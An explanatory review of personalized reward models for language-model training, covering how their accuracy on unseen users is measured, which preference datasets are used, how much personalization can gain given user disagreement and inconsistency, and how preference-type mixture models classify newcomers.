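# How much personalized reward models improve on one shared model for unseen users

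## What is being compared, and how is it measured?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores responses to a prompt, giving higher scores to responses people prefer. Developers use reward models to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They usually fit one reward model to the pooled judgments of many people and use it for everyone. But people disagree about how long, blunt or religious an answer should be, so researchers have developed personalized reward models, whose scores depend on who the user is. The practical value of these models depends largely on how well they work for people who were absent from training, since developers can't collect data from every future user in advance. How much better a personalized model predicts those people's choices depends a good deal on what it is compared with.

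### From a choice to a score

Reward models are trained on preference comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected such comparisons for a narrow task, summarizing Reddit posts. Hired labelers chose between two summaries of the same post. To build the reward model, the researchers took a language model, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it until the preferred summaries tended to get the higher number. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. A penalty kept this second model close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores are unreliable on text unlike its training data.

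A reward model can also select responses after the chatbot has been trained. The chatbot drafts several responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) mentions both uses. Personalizing by choosing among drafts takes fewer resources, since one chatbot can then serve many users with different reward models.

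Most of this work turns scores into predictions with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y and y′ for the two responses, and r(x, y) for the score of response y. Then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the first response 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if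 the person chose the first response and 1.31 if they chose the second.

Nothing in that formula refers to the person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that it amounts to modeling the average opinion of a population. Imagine that Ana's gap between two responses is +1 and Ben's is −1. Ana picks the first response 73% of the time and Ben 27% of the time, their pooled choices split evenly, and the best a shared model can do is to score the two responses the same. A personalized model adds the user u to the score, in the notation of Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*:

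P(y preferred to y′ by user u) = σ(r(x, y, u) − r(x, y′, u)).

Now Ana's gap and Ben's gap can have opposite signs. The formula may represent the user as a preference type, a set of personal weights, an embedding (a list of numbers) or a written profile.

All of these require data that records who made each choice. An anonymous ID is enough, but many preference datasets lack even that, which is one reason researchers keep using the same few datasets.

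### Known users and newcomers

The easiest test for a personalized model is to predict a user's choice in a new comparison when that user's earlier choices were in the training data. Barreto and colleagues call success on this test intra-user generalisation. They contrast it with inter-user generalisation, which means predicting the choices of anyone in the population, including people who contributed no training data.

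Unseen users fall into two groups. Some have supplied a few comparisons of their own, called adaptation examples, from which the model can estimate their preferences. For users who have supplied none, the model has to fall back on a default unless it has other information about them, such as a demographic profile. With only that default, it works like a shared model for those users.

Papers that report accuracy on unseen users nearly always mean people who have provided some examples for the model to adapt to. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines unseen users in a footnote as people who take no part in training but provide a few preference examples at test time. The number of examples varies between studies and datasets. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which gives each user personal weights over shared scoring functions, fitted new users on 50 comparisons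 each in one dataset, 9 in another and an average of about 4 in a third. Dong and colleagues planned for 30 to 300. Fifty comparisons is a lot to ask of someone who has just opened an account, so accuracy measured after 50 is little guide to accuracy on the first day of use.

Bose and colleagues followed a fairly standard experimental routine. They split the users at random into two equal groups, seen and unseen, and divided each person's comparisons into a part for fitting and a part for testing. They trained the shared scoring functions on the seen group, froze them, and then fitted only the personal weights of each unseen user. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) also kept all the pairs from one turn of a conversation on the same side of the split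 between training and test. These pairs share a prompt and often a response, so memorizing one would make it easier for a model to predict the others.

### Accuracy and the two gains

The usual yardstick is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the user's chosen response above the rejected one. For a user u with n held-out comparisons,

accuracy(u) = (number of comparisons with r(x, chosen, u) > r(x, rejected, u)) / n.

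Random guessing scores 50%. The measure doesn't account for the size of the gap, so predictions of 51% and 99% count the same if both favor the right response. This is harmless when the reward model only has to pick the better of two finished responses. The measure misses more when the score is used in reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward also matters.

Cai and colleagues compute accuracy for each user and then average over users. The alternative is to pool all the comparisons and compute one overall accuracy. Suppose the model gets 9 of one user's 10 held-out comparisons right and 54 of another user's 90. The average over users is 75%, and the pooled accuracy is 63%. Averaging over users fits a question about people better, because pooling gives more weight to users with more comparisons.

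Individual users' scores are also very noisy. Eldagla and colleagues had a median of 15 held-out pairs per user in one of their datasets. With 15 pairs, each pair changes a user's accuracy by nearly 7 points, and the standard error is about 12 points if the true accuracy is 65%. A gain of a point or two can therefore be detected only in an average over many users.

A personalized model's accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of two other models, one off-the-shelf and one shared. The off-the-shelf model is a published reward model that the researchers use unchanged. In several of these papers it is Skywork-Reward, an openly available model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The shared model is a reward model that the researchers train on everyone's pooled preference comparisons from the dataset used for the test. They train the personalized model on the same comparisons, with information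 about who made each one.

Suppose an off-the-shelf reward model is 60% accurate, a shared model trained on the dataset is 66% accurate, and a personalized model trained on the same data is 68% accurate. The retraining gain is the shared model's accuracy minus the off-the-shelf model's, here six points. It comes from learning the dataset's kinds of prompt, its style of response and the tastes its participants have in common. The personal gain is the personalized model's accuracy minus the shared model's, here two points. Anyone who compares only the personalized and off-the-shelf models will wrongly attribute all eight points to personalization. Either gain can be negative. For example, a personalized model that fits the noise in a new user's few examples will do worse than the shared model.

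The subtraction is fair only if personalization is the sole difference between the shared and personalized models. Bose and colleagues come close to this. They use a frozen Skywork model to turn each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers. Their shared model learns one weighted sum of those numbers, while their personalized model learns several and mixes them differently for each user. Eldagla and colleagues use a tighter control. They write each user's weights as w̄ + δ(u), where w̄ is shared by the population and δ(u) is the user's deviation from it. They fit both parts together, then set every deviation to zero and score the same test pairs again. The one weakness is that w̄ was fitted together with the deviations, so it may be slightly worse than the best shared model trained on its own.

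Two reporting habits can make gains look larger than they are. Eldagla and colleagues also compare a user's own fitted scoring rule with that of another user picked at random, and treat the difference as the benefit of personalization. This is a good check on whether a model has learned anything specific to the user, but another user's rule is likely to predict worse than the population average, so the difference can exceed the gain over a shared model. The other habit is to report gains as relative percentages, as Cai and colleagues do, using the best competing method as the base. A rise from 64% to 65%, for example, is one percentage point, or 1.6% in relative terms.

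### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from six datasets. Four of them record the choices of real people and two simulate their users.

| Dataset | Who the users are | Real people? | Number of users | Comparisons per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Paid online participants, born in 75 countries | Yes | 1,500 | Median 19 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Labelers hired to judge summaries | Yes | 40 with at least 50 comparisons | About 3,750 |
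| Chatbot Arena, with user identities | Visitors to a public website | Yes | 13,383 (131 after filtering) | About 2.5 on average (median 7 after filtering) |
| Community Alignment | Paid annotators in five countries | Yes | 3,603 | Median 67 |
| PersonalLLM | Weighted mixes of ten reward models | No | As many as the researcher wants | As many as the researcher wants |
| P-SOUPS | GPT-4 following a stated preference | No | 6 in the version that Dong and colleagues used | About 53,000 samples in all |

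PRISM comes closest to the situation that personalization is meant for. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited English-speaking participants in late 2023 to talk to 21 language models about subjects of their own choosing, and encouraged them to raise values and controversies. Up to four models responded to a participant's opening message. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, with no guidelines on what makes a response good. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two responses at a time. These later pairs are more alike in style and content, so they give a person less to choose between. The researchers also instructed the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, so a reward model trained on longer answers has something to learn from this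 data besides individual taste.

PRISM contains ratings, so researchers have to construct the comparisons themselves, and their counts differ as a result. Four rated responses yield up to six pairs. The median of 19 in the table is the number of conversation turns, not pairs. Ryan and colleagues took every pair within a turn, dropped those with nearly equal ratings, and filtered the rest, which left a median of 22 pairs per user across 723 users.

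Reddit TL;DR is an odd place to look for personal taste. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers to agree with the researchers about what makes a good summary and monitored that agreement throughout. Its attraction is volume. The 40 labelers whom Cai and colleagues retain have about 3,750 comparisons each, though the researchers deliberately use only 100 or 150 per person for training, to imitate scarce feedback. (Forty times 3,750 is 150,000, more than double the 64,832 comparisons on Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues describe, so the later work must draw on a larger release or count differently.)

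Chatbot Arena has the opposite problem, with many users but very little data from each. Visitors to the site ask a question, see answers from two anonymous chatbots, and vote between them. LMSYS (2023), the group behind the site, released 33,000 of these conversations with anonymized user IDs. Ryan and colleagues kept users with at least five comparisons, used a language model to discard questions with little room for personal preference, and then kept only the pairs on which five AI judges disagreed strongly. That left 131 people. They put PRISM through similar filters and named the combined result PersonalRewardBench. Because the last filter is designed to remove easy pairs, accuracy on this benchmark should be closer to 50% than accuracy on unfiltered data, and the two can't be compared directly.

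Community Alignment is the newest and largest of the human datasets. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue that the candidate responses in earlier datasets, including PRISM, are too similar to reveal what people disagree about. They therefore prompted a model to write several responses at once, representing diverse values, and asked annotators to pick one of four. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses. The figure of 15,000 participants sometimes cited for the dataset comes from a separate survey in the same paper. Eldagla and colleagues worked with 200 English-language annotators who had a median of 225 pairs each. Picking one response out of four implies three pairs, since the chosen response is preferred to each of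 the others.

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) simulates users with ten existing reward models, each of which scored eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, and that user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the ten models' scores. A setting called α controls how much the users differ. When α is very small, each user nearly copies one reward model, while a larger α blends the models and makes the users more alike. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that these users faithfully represent human behavior. Bose and colleagues generated 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen users this way. For each prompt, they stored the user's highest- and lowest-scored responses, which makes the preference about as clear as the data allows.

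Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) built the disagreement in P-SOUPS by hand. In *Personalized Soups*, they defined three dimensions (expertise, informativeness and style) with two opposed preferences on each, such as concise versus very informative. One of these six preferences is for an unfriendly answer. A language model wrote responses to 10,000 prompts with these preferences in its instructions, and GPT-4 then judged pairs of responses by one stated preference at a time. Taking one side on each dimension gives eight combinations, but Dong and colleagues list six users, which matches the number of single preferences.

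## How much could any personalized model gain?

A personalized model can beat a shared one only where people disagree about which of two responses is better. This limits how much any method can gain, and the limit varies widely across datasets. It is above 40 points in one simulated dataset but probably between 5 and 13 points among the labelers of Reddit TL;DR.

### The best shared choice and the best personal choice

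Take one prompt with two responses. Let z(u) be the probability that user u picks the first response, and let E stand for the average over all users. Barreto and colleagues describe the problem as a game. A player bets on one of the two responses, then meets a random user, and wins if that user picks the same one. Betting on the first response wins with probability E z, and betting on the second wins with probability 1 − E z. A player who has to bet before meeting the user can therefore do no better than

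best shared accuracy = max(E z, 1 − E z).

A player who meets the user first can bet on whichever response that user leans toward. The average chance of winning is then

best personal accuracy = E max(z, 1 − z).

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because a player who knows the user can always ignore that knowledge and make the shared bet. Formally, max(z, 1 − z) is at least z and at least 1 − z for each user, so its average is at least E z and at least 1 − E z.

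The two accuracies are equal when no user leans against the shared choice, even if some lean toward it more strongly than others. If Ana picks the first response 95% of the time and Ben picks it 55% of the time, both players bet on the first response and both win 75% of the time. When the first response is the better shared bet, the difference between the two accuracies is the average over users of max(0, 1 − 2z), where z is the probability that a user picks the first response. A user who picks it at least half the time contributes 0 to this average, one who picks it 40% of the time contributes 0.2, and one who never picks it contributes 1. The possible gain therefore depends on how many users prefer the other response and how consistently they pick it.

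Barreto and colleagues describe a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the first answer fails 49% of users every time, and mixing the two answers in proportion fails everyone about half the time. A perfect personalized model would satisfy everyone, a gain of 49 percentage points over always giving the first answer. Barreto and colleagues also show that when all users share the same preferences, letting the model distinguish between them cannot improve the best achievable result and may increase the training data needed to reach it.

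Real datasets mix pairs that users agree on with pairs that they disagree on. Suppose users are unanimous on 50 pairs out of 100, split 80/20 on 30 and split 60/40 on 20. The best shared model predicts the majority choice on every pair and scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 86%. A perfect personalized model scores 100%, so no method could gain more than 14 points. Of those points, 6 come from the 80/20 pairs and 8 from the 60/40 pairs.

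### People who contradict themselves

The 100% figure assumes that people always choose according to their preferences. Suppose instead that each user picks against their preference 10% of the time, through inattention or because the choice is close.

| Pairs | How preferences split | Best shared model, no slips | Best shared model, 10% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Unanimous | 100% | 90% |
| 30 | 80/20 | 80% | 74% |
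| 20 | 60/40 | 60% | 58% |
| All 100 | | 86% | 78.8% |

A perfect personalized model now scores 90%, and the possible gain falls from 14 points to 11.2. The general rule is simple. Let a be the share of cases in which a model identifies the user's underlying preference, and let ε be the rate at which users slip. Then

measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

The first product covers cases where the model is right and the user follows their preference. The second covers cases where the model is wrong and the user chooses against their preference, so the two match by chance. Subtracting one model's accuracy from another's cancels the standalone ε term and leaves the true difference multiplied by (1 − 2ε). With ε at 0.1, the factor is 0.8, so a true difference of 14 points would be measured as 11.2. If users chose by coin flip, ε would be 0.5 and no gain would be measurable.

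How often people slip is hard to measure because most preference datasets never ask anyone the same question twice. Dong and colleagues suppose that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9, citing the reliability coefficients of 0.7 to 0.9 that survey researchers consider desirable. Those coefficients are closer to correlations than to shares of repeated choices, so a 10% slip rate is only a reasonable guess.

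One recent retest points to a higher rate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, where only one answer in each pair drew on stored personal information. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

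A 10% slip rate would produce 82% agreement (0.9² + 0.1²), more than the observed 68%, because two answers match when the person slips neither time or both times. If everyone slips equally often on every pair, 68% agreement implies a slip rate of 20%. The factor is then 0.6, and the 14 points shrink to 8.4. With only ten people, sampling error alone leaves slip rates from about 12% to 31% plausible. The researchers also counted only a repeated preference for the same response as agreement, so a switch to "about the same" lowers the agreement rate.

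The average slip rate may also be the wrong one to use, because only slips on contested pairs reduce the gain. Slips on unanimous pairs lower the shared and personal scores equally. If contested pairs tend to be close calls, people will slip more often on them. At the slip rate of about 29% implied by the "slightly better" judgments, the possible gain in the example would be only 6 points.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used accidental repeats in PRISM to check its participants' consistency. They found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical items. In 136 of these (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that some recorded disagreement comes from people with no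 settled preference, and that researchers should check for stable preferences before personalizing.

This evidence can't be converted into a slip rate, because a 15-point shift may not reverse a choice between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses one response in 75% of contexts still has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. For that person z is 0.75, so even a perfect personalized model would predict their choice correctly only 75% of the time.

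### Room for personalization in three datasets

Dong and colleagues call the gap between a shared model's accuracy and the users' own consistency the "room for personalization". To compare datasets, they measured how often users disagreed. They call a pair controversial, or contested, if at least one user disagrees with the rest, and highly contested if at least 30% of users disagree with the majority.

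| Dataset | Users | Contested pairs | Highly contested pairs | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 real labelers | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

The share of contested pairs is a crude measure, because a single dissenter makes a pair contested and a larger group is more likely to contain one. The rate at which each user agrees with the majority is more useful, because it approximates the best shared model's accuracy for that user.

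In P-SOUPS, predicting the majority's choice barely beats guessing, so a perfect personalized model could gain between 41 and 49 points per user. This is unsurprising, since the dataset was built from opposed preferences. In most of PersonalLLM's contested pairs, one or two users disagree with the other six or seven, and the possible gain varies widely between users. A perfect personalized model could add only 7 points for the user who agrees with the majority 93% of the time, but 67 points for the one who agrees 33% of the time. An average gain would hide this difference, so Dong and colleagues classify anyone below 50% as a minority user and recommend reporting accuracy for each user separately.

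TL;DR is the only one of the three with real people, and its figures allow a closer estimate. If all five labelers judged every pair, the 27% of pairs that were highly contested must have split 3–2, while 22% split 4–1 and 51% were unanimous. Siding with the majority would then match 0.51 × 100 + 0.22 × 80 + 0.27 × 60 = 84.8% of the labelers' choices, which fits the reported range of 81% to 87%.

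But 84.8% is too high an estimate of the shared model's accuracy, because the majority of five includes the user's own vote. If five labelers flipped coins, each would agree with the majority 69% of the time. Predicting each labeler from the other four, and counting a 2–2 tie as half right, gives 76.7%. This is probably too low, since four votes are an imperfect guide to the opinion of a whole population. The best shared model should score between 77% and 85% for a new labeler from the same pool.

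The calculation also depends on the labelers' own consistency, which Dong and colleagues mark with a question mark for TL;DR. The recorded votes already include the labelers' mistakes, so only the personalized model's ceiling needs adjusting. If that ceiling is 90%, the possible gain is between 5 and 13 points. A much lower ceiling is unlikely. By the same arithmetic, two different TL;DR labelers agree on 75% of pairs, more often than the ten people in the retest agreed with themselves. The researchers had trained the TL;DR labelers to apply common criteria, so they are presumably more consistent than ordinary users, and also less varied in their tastes.

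The simulated users in P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM never contradict themselves, so their ceiling is 100% by construction. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, gains were larger where there was more room to improve, with the largest on P-SOUPS and little on TL;DR. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) has a similarly high ceiling. Given the written criteria that define what each user wants, the language model Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly about 98% to 99% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the best reward model. *Personalized RewardBench* attributes the gap to the reward models' failure to infer what users want, which may be right for this benchmark. But the gap doesn't show how much a model could gain on real people, because they don't choose by applying a fixed list of criteria.

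The TL;DR calculation could be repeated on the Community Alignment prompts that many people judged, but not on PRISM, where only one person judged each set of responses.

### When the responses are too alike

The limit also depends on which responses people see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, the two groups can't express this preference and will choose based on wording or length instead.

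The possible gain can depend heavily on how many comparisons involve something users disagree about. Suppose 40% of users always prefer a religious reply to a secular one, the rest always prefer the secular reply, and everyone agrees about everything else. If 15% of comparisons set a religious reply against a secular one, a perfect personalized model gains 0.15 × 40 = 6 points over the best shared model. If 60% of comparisons do, it gains 24 points with the same users.

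Zhang and colleagues tested whether chatbots produce the variety that people want. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and picked one of four short responses to each. One response was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers chose the other three so that two stood at opposite ends of a value dimension and one was balanced.

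Most prompts used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and tolerance. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 along its dimension and averaged each person's scores.

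They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, 20 times each. GPT-4o judged where each answer fell relative to the balanced response. Its judgments matched the researchers' hand labels 80% to 91% of the time.

People's scores centered on "balanced" but varied widely, and every country had sizable groups with each combination of values. The scores were distributed similarly across countries, so knowing a user's nationality would do little to help a model predict these preferences. In English, nearly all the models' scores were secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. The models' answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way, but less strongly, while in Hindi some models' answers shifted toward traditional and survival values.

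The human half of this comparison is weaker than the sample size suggests. The main analysis excludes every case in which a participant picked the default Llama answer, which was 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. That leaves roughly three choices per dimension for estimating a typical American's position. With so few choices, random picking alone would spread people widely, so some of the spread must be noise. The default's popularity also matters in itself, because Americans picked one generic answer out of four most of the time, even though it often split the vote with another response from the same side of the value dimension.

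*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and compared embeddings of their answers to measure similarity in wording and meaning. A score of 1 means the embeddings are identical. For the models the paper reports in detail, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random answers to unrelated requests.

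*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this contrast exaggerates the effect, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the lower end of the range for different models. Some excess similarity remained, since the original same-request pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The objection doesn't apply to Zhang and colleagues' finding, because they classified answers by the values expressed.

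People can disagree even when responses are similar. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgments on each of many response pairs and found frequent disagreement. But personalization can't always help when votes are split. If two responses are nearly interchangeable, every user may be close to z = 0.5. The votes then divide evenly, and the best shared and personalized models both score about 50%. Distinguishing this from a real difference in taste requires repeated judgments from the same people, or enough other choices by each person to show a pattern.

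Zhang and colleagues' remedy, the method behind Community Alignment, is to have one model write several deliberately varied responses together. They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. When models wrote four responses independently, 15% of sets included at least one traditional response and 30% included at least one that expressed survival values. These shares rose to 60% and 53% when a model wrote all four together.

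The researchers also tested whether the added variety helps models learn preferences. They built three training sets from the opening prompts in PRISM. The first used responses sampled independently from one Llama model, the second used the original PRISM responses from 21 models, and the third used varied responses from one Llama model. GPT-4o chose the response closest to a given value, and the researchers trained chatbots on those choices. GPT-4o then compared each trained chatbot's answers with those of the untrained version. The table shows the trained chatbot's win rate for one of the training methods, direct preference optimization. This method trains a chatbot on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. A win rate of 50% means no change.

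| Value to learn | One model, independent responses | 21 models, independent responses | One model, varied responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

These figures are for the smaller of two Llama models. The larger model and the other training methods mostly showed gains too, though sometimes of only a few points. Varied responses did not always help. When the researchers put examples in the smaller model's prompt instead of training it, the win rate for survival values was 42.8% with varied responses and 49.4% with the original PRISM ones.

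The experiment is good evidence that a dataset has to contain a difference before a model can learn it. It is weaker evidence of how much personalization helps. GPT-4o simulated the users, following one value at a time, and also graded the results, so the experiment didn't test predicting inconsistent users with mixed tastes from a few examples. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from personalization on the human choices in Community Alignment.

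Variety also matters after training, because a reward model that picks among a chatbot's drafts can only choose from what the chatbot writes. If all the drafts for the grieving user are secular, a reward model that has correctly learned the user's faith will still pick a secular reply. Developers would also need varied drafts to give users the gain measured on varied pairs, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting can produce them.

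## How do models built on preference types handle a newcomer?

A preference type is a group of users whom a model treats as having the same reward function. During training, the model learns one reward function per type and how common each type is. It then only has to identify which type a newcomer belongs to, which may take just a few comparisons, rather than learn their tastes from scratch. This can fail if the model picks the wrong type, the types reflect noise in the training data, or the newcomer doesn't fit any type.

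### Working out a newcomer's type

Suppose there are K types. Write π_k for the share of users who belong to type k, and r_k for that type's reward function. The probability that a user picked at random prefers response y to response y′ is then

P(y preferred to y′) = Σ_k π_k σ(r_k(x, y) − r_k(x, y′)).

This mixture model applies the usual logistic formula to each type separately, then averages the results, giving more weight to common types.

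Suppose a model has two preference types that differ only in their taste for length. Type A makes up 70% of users and picks the longer response with probability 0.7. Type B makes up 30% and picks it with probability 0.4. For a newcomer who has supplied no comparisons, the model predicts that they will pick the longer response with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61.

The newcomer then judges five pairs and picks the shorter response in four of them. To update the type probabilities, multiply each type's share by the probability that a member of that type would make these choices:

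- Type A: 0.7 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.0040
- Type B: 0.3 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.0156

The probability that the newcomer is type B is now 0.0156 / (0.0040 + 0.0156), or about 80%. The probability that they pick the longer response next time falls to 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 46%, so the model now predicts that they will pick the shorter one.

The model can also update after every choice. Each time a new user picks the shorter response, the odds that they are type B double, because type B users make that pick twice as often as type A users (0.6 against 0.3). Each time they pick the longer response, the odds are multiplied by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.

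| Newcomer's latest choice | Probability of type B | Predicted chance of picking the longer response next |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 30% | 61% |
| Shorter | 46% | 56% |
| Shorter | 63% | 51% |
| Shorter | 77% | 47% |
| Shorter | 87% | 44% |
| Longer | 80% | 46% |

This newcomer was unusually easy to classify. If they had picked the shorter response three times out of five, the probability of type B would have been just 53%, and the model would still have predicted the longer response. Only 34% of type B newcomers pick the shorter response four or five times, and 3% of type A newcomers do so by chance. Averaged over all newcomers, five comparisons raise accuracy from 61% to 62.2%. Twenty raise it to about 65%, and knowing everyone's type for certain would raise it to 67%.

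A newcomer is easier to match to a type when the types differ more sharply on the pairs the newcomer sees. If type A picked the longer response 90% of the time and type B 10% of the time, seeing the newcomer pick the shorter response once would multiply the odds of type B by nine. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to choosing what to ask. Its system asks direct questions, such as how much detail the user wants, instead of showing pairs. In one version, it keeps a probability for each user type, updates these after every answer, and can pick the next question to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. It then averages over the types to predict preferences it never asked about. In tests on simulated users, choosing questions this way reduced the number needed by about one per conversation. Most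 of the benefit came from learning in advance which preferences tend to go together.

### Learning the types from training data

The training data records who made each choice but not which type they belong to. The standard solution is expectation–maximization, which starts from a guess about the types and then alternates between two steps:

1. For every training user, compute the probability of each type, exactly as for the newcomer above.
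2. Refit the types. Each type's share becomes the average of the users' probabilities for that type. Its reward function is retrained on everyone's comparisons, weighted by those same probabilities.

A training user with an 80% probability of type B counts mostly toward type B's reward function and slightly toward type A's. Suppose there are three training users, who picked the longer response in four, three and one of their five comparisons. Starting from the two types above, their probabilities of being type B are 8%, 24% and 80%. Refitting raises type B's share from 30% to 37%. It also lowers the rate of picking the longer response from 0.40 to 0.33 for type B and from 0.70 to 0.65 for type A. The process repeats from these new figures until they settle.

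*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) adapts this procedure to direct preference optimization, and so trains one chatbot per type instead of one reward model per type. A response's score for a type depends on how much more likely that type's chatbot is to write it than the original chatbot is. A newcomer's comparisons can therefore update the type probabilities in the usual way.

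The types a model learns depend on its starting guess. If two types begin with identical reward functions, no user's choices fit one better than the other, so refitting leaves them identical. Chidambaram and colleagues start from groups found by K-means, which sorts items around K central points, and they list sensitivity to the starting point as a limitation. They also assume that a person's type is unrelated to the prompts they see. PRISM's participants chose their own topics, so types learned from its data could partly reflect what people talk about instead of what they like.

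Fitting a separate model to each user and then grouping similar models is simpler, but the individual models are very noisy when each person has made only a few comparisons. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) compares several methods of this kind with one that pools feedback within each group while repeatedly reassigning users among the groups. When feedback was sparse, the pooling method produced tighter and better separated groups.

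No algorithm can find the types if each person makes only one choice between two responses. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with a population in which half the users have exactly the opposite tastes of the other half. Choices between any two responses then split 50/50, as they would if all users were indifferent. Offering three responses solves the problem. If one half scores three responses at 2, 0 and −2 and the other half scores them at −2, 0 and 2, the three-way version of the logistic formula gives the responses 44%, 12% and 44% of the choices. Indifferent users would choose each response a third of the time.

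Several two-way choices per person also help, but they may hide some reactions. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people or reactions that a forced choice can't record, such as finding two responses equally good.

### Putting each user in a single group

Some methods assign each user to a single type instead of using probabilities. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), each type has its own reward model. In every round, the algorithm moves each user to the type whose reward model makes their choices most probable, then retrains each model on its own members' comparisons. A newcomer has to supply comparisons so that the algorithm can place them by the same rule. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on pairs of opposed preferences from P-SOUPS, with GPT-4 simulating 30 training users and 10 test users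 on each side. After the fourth round, every user was in the right group. This was an easy test because there were only two groups, with opposite preferences.

The assignment rule treats a user's type as certain and ignores how common each type is. In the length example, it would assign a newcomer who picked the shorter response in three of five comparisons to type B and start predicting that they will prefer shorter responses. After five comparisons, its accuracy averaged over all newcomers would be 60.5%, slightly worse than the 61% from ignoring their choices.

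Clustering algorithms such as K-means also return as many groups as the researcher asks for, whether or not the groups are real. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) divided 21 of the Reddit TL;DR labelers into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The two models were 53.2% and 52.7% accurate, against 52.1% for one model trained on everyone. They conclude that the group models fit people better, but all three accuracies are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

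The groups may be noise. They were based on a list of 16 numbers that the model learned for each labeler. The most similar pair of labelers that the researchers mention had a cosine similarity of 0.45, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. Among 21 random lists, about one of the 210 possible pairs would exceed 0.6 on average.

A model that has found real preference types must still match each newcomer to the right one. For each group of users, Chidambaram and colleagues report the result from whichever chatbot suits that group best. This shows whether training produced a suitable chatbot for each group, but not whether the model could match a newcomer to it.

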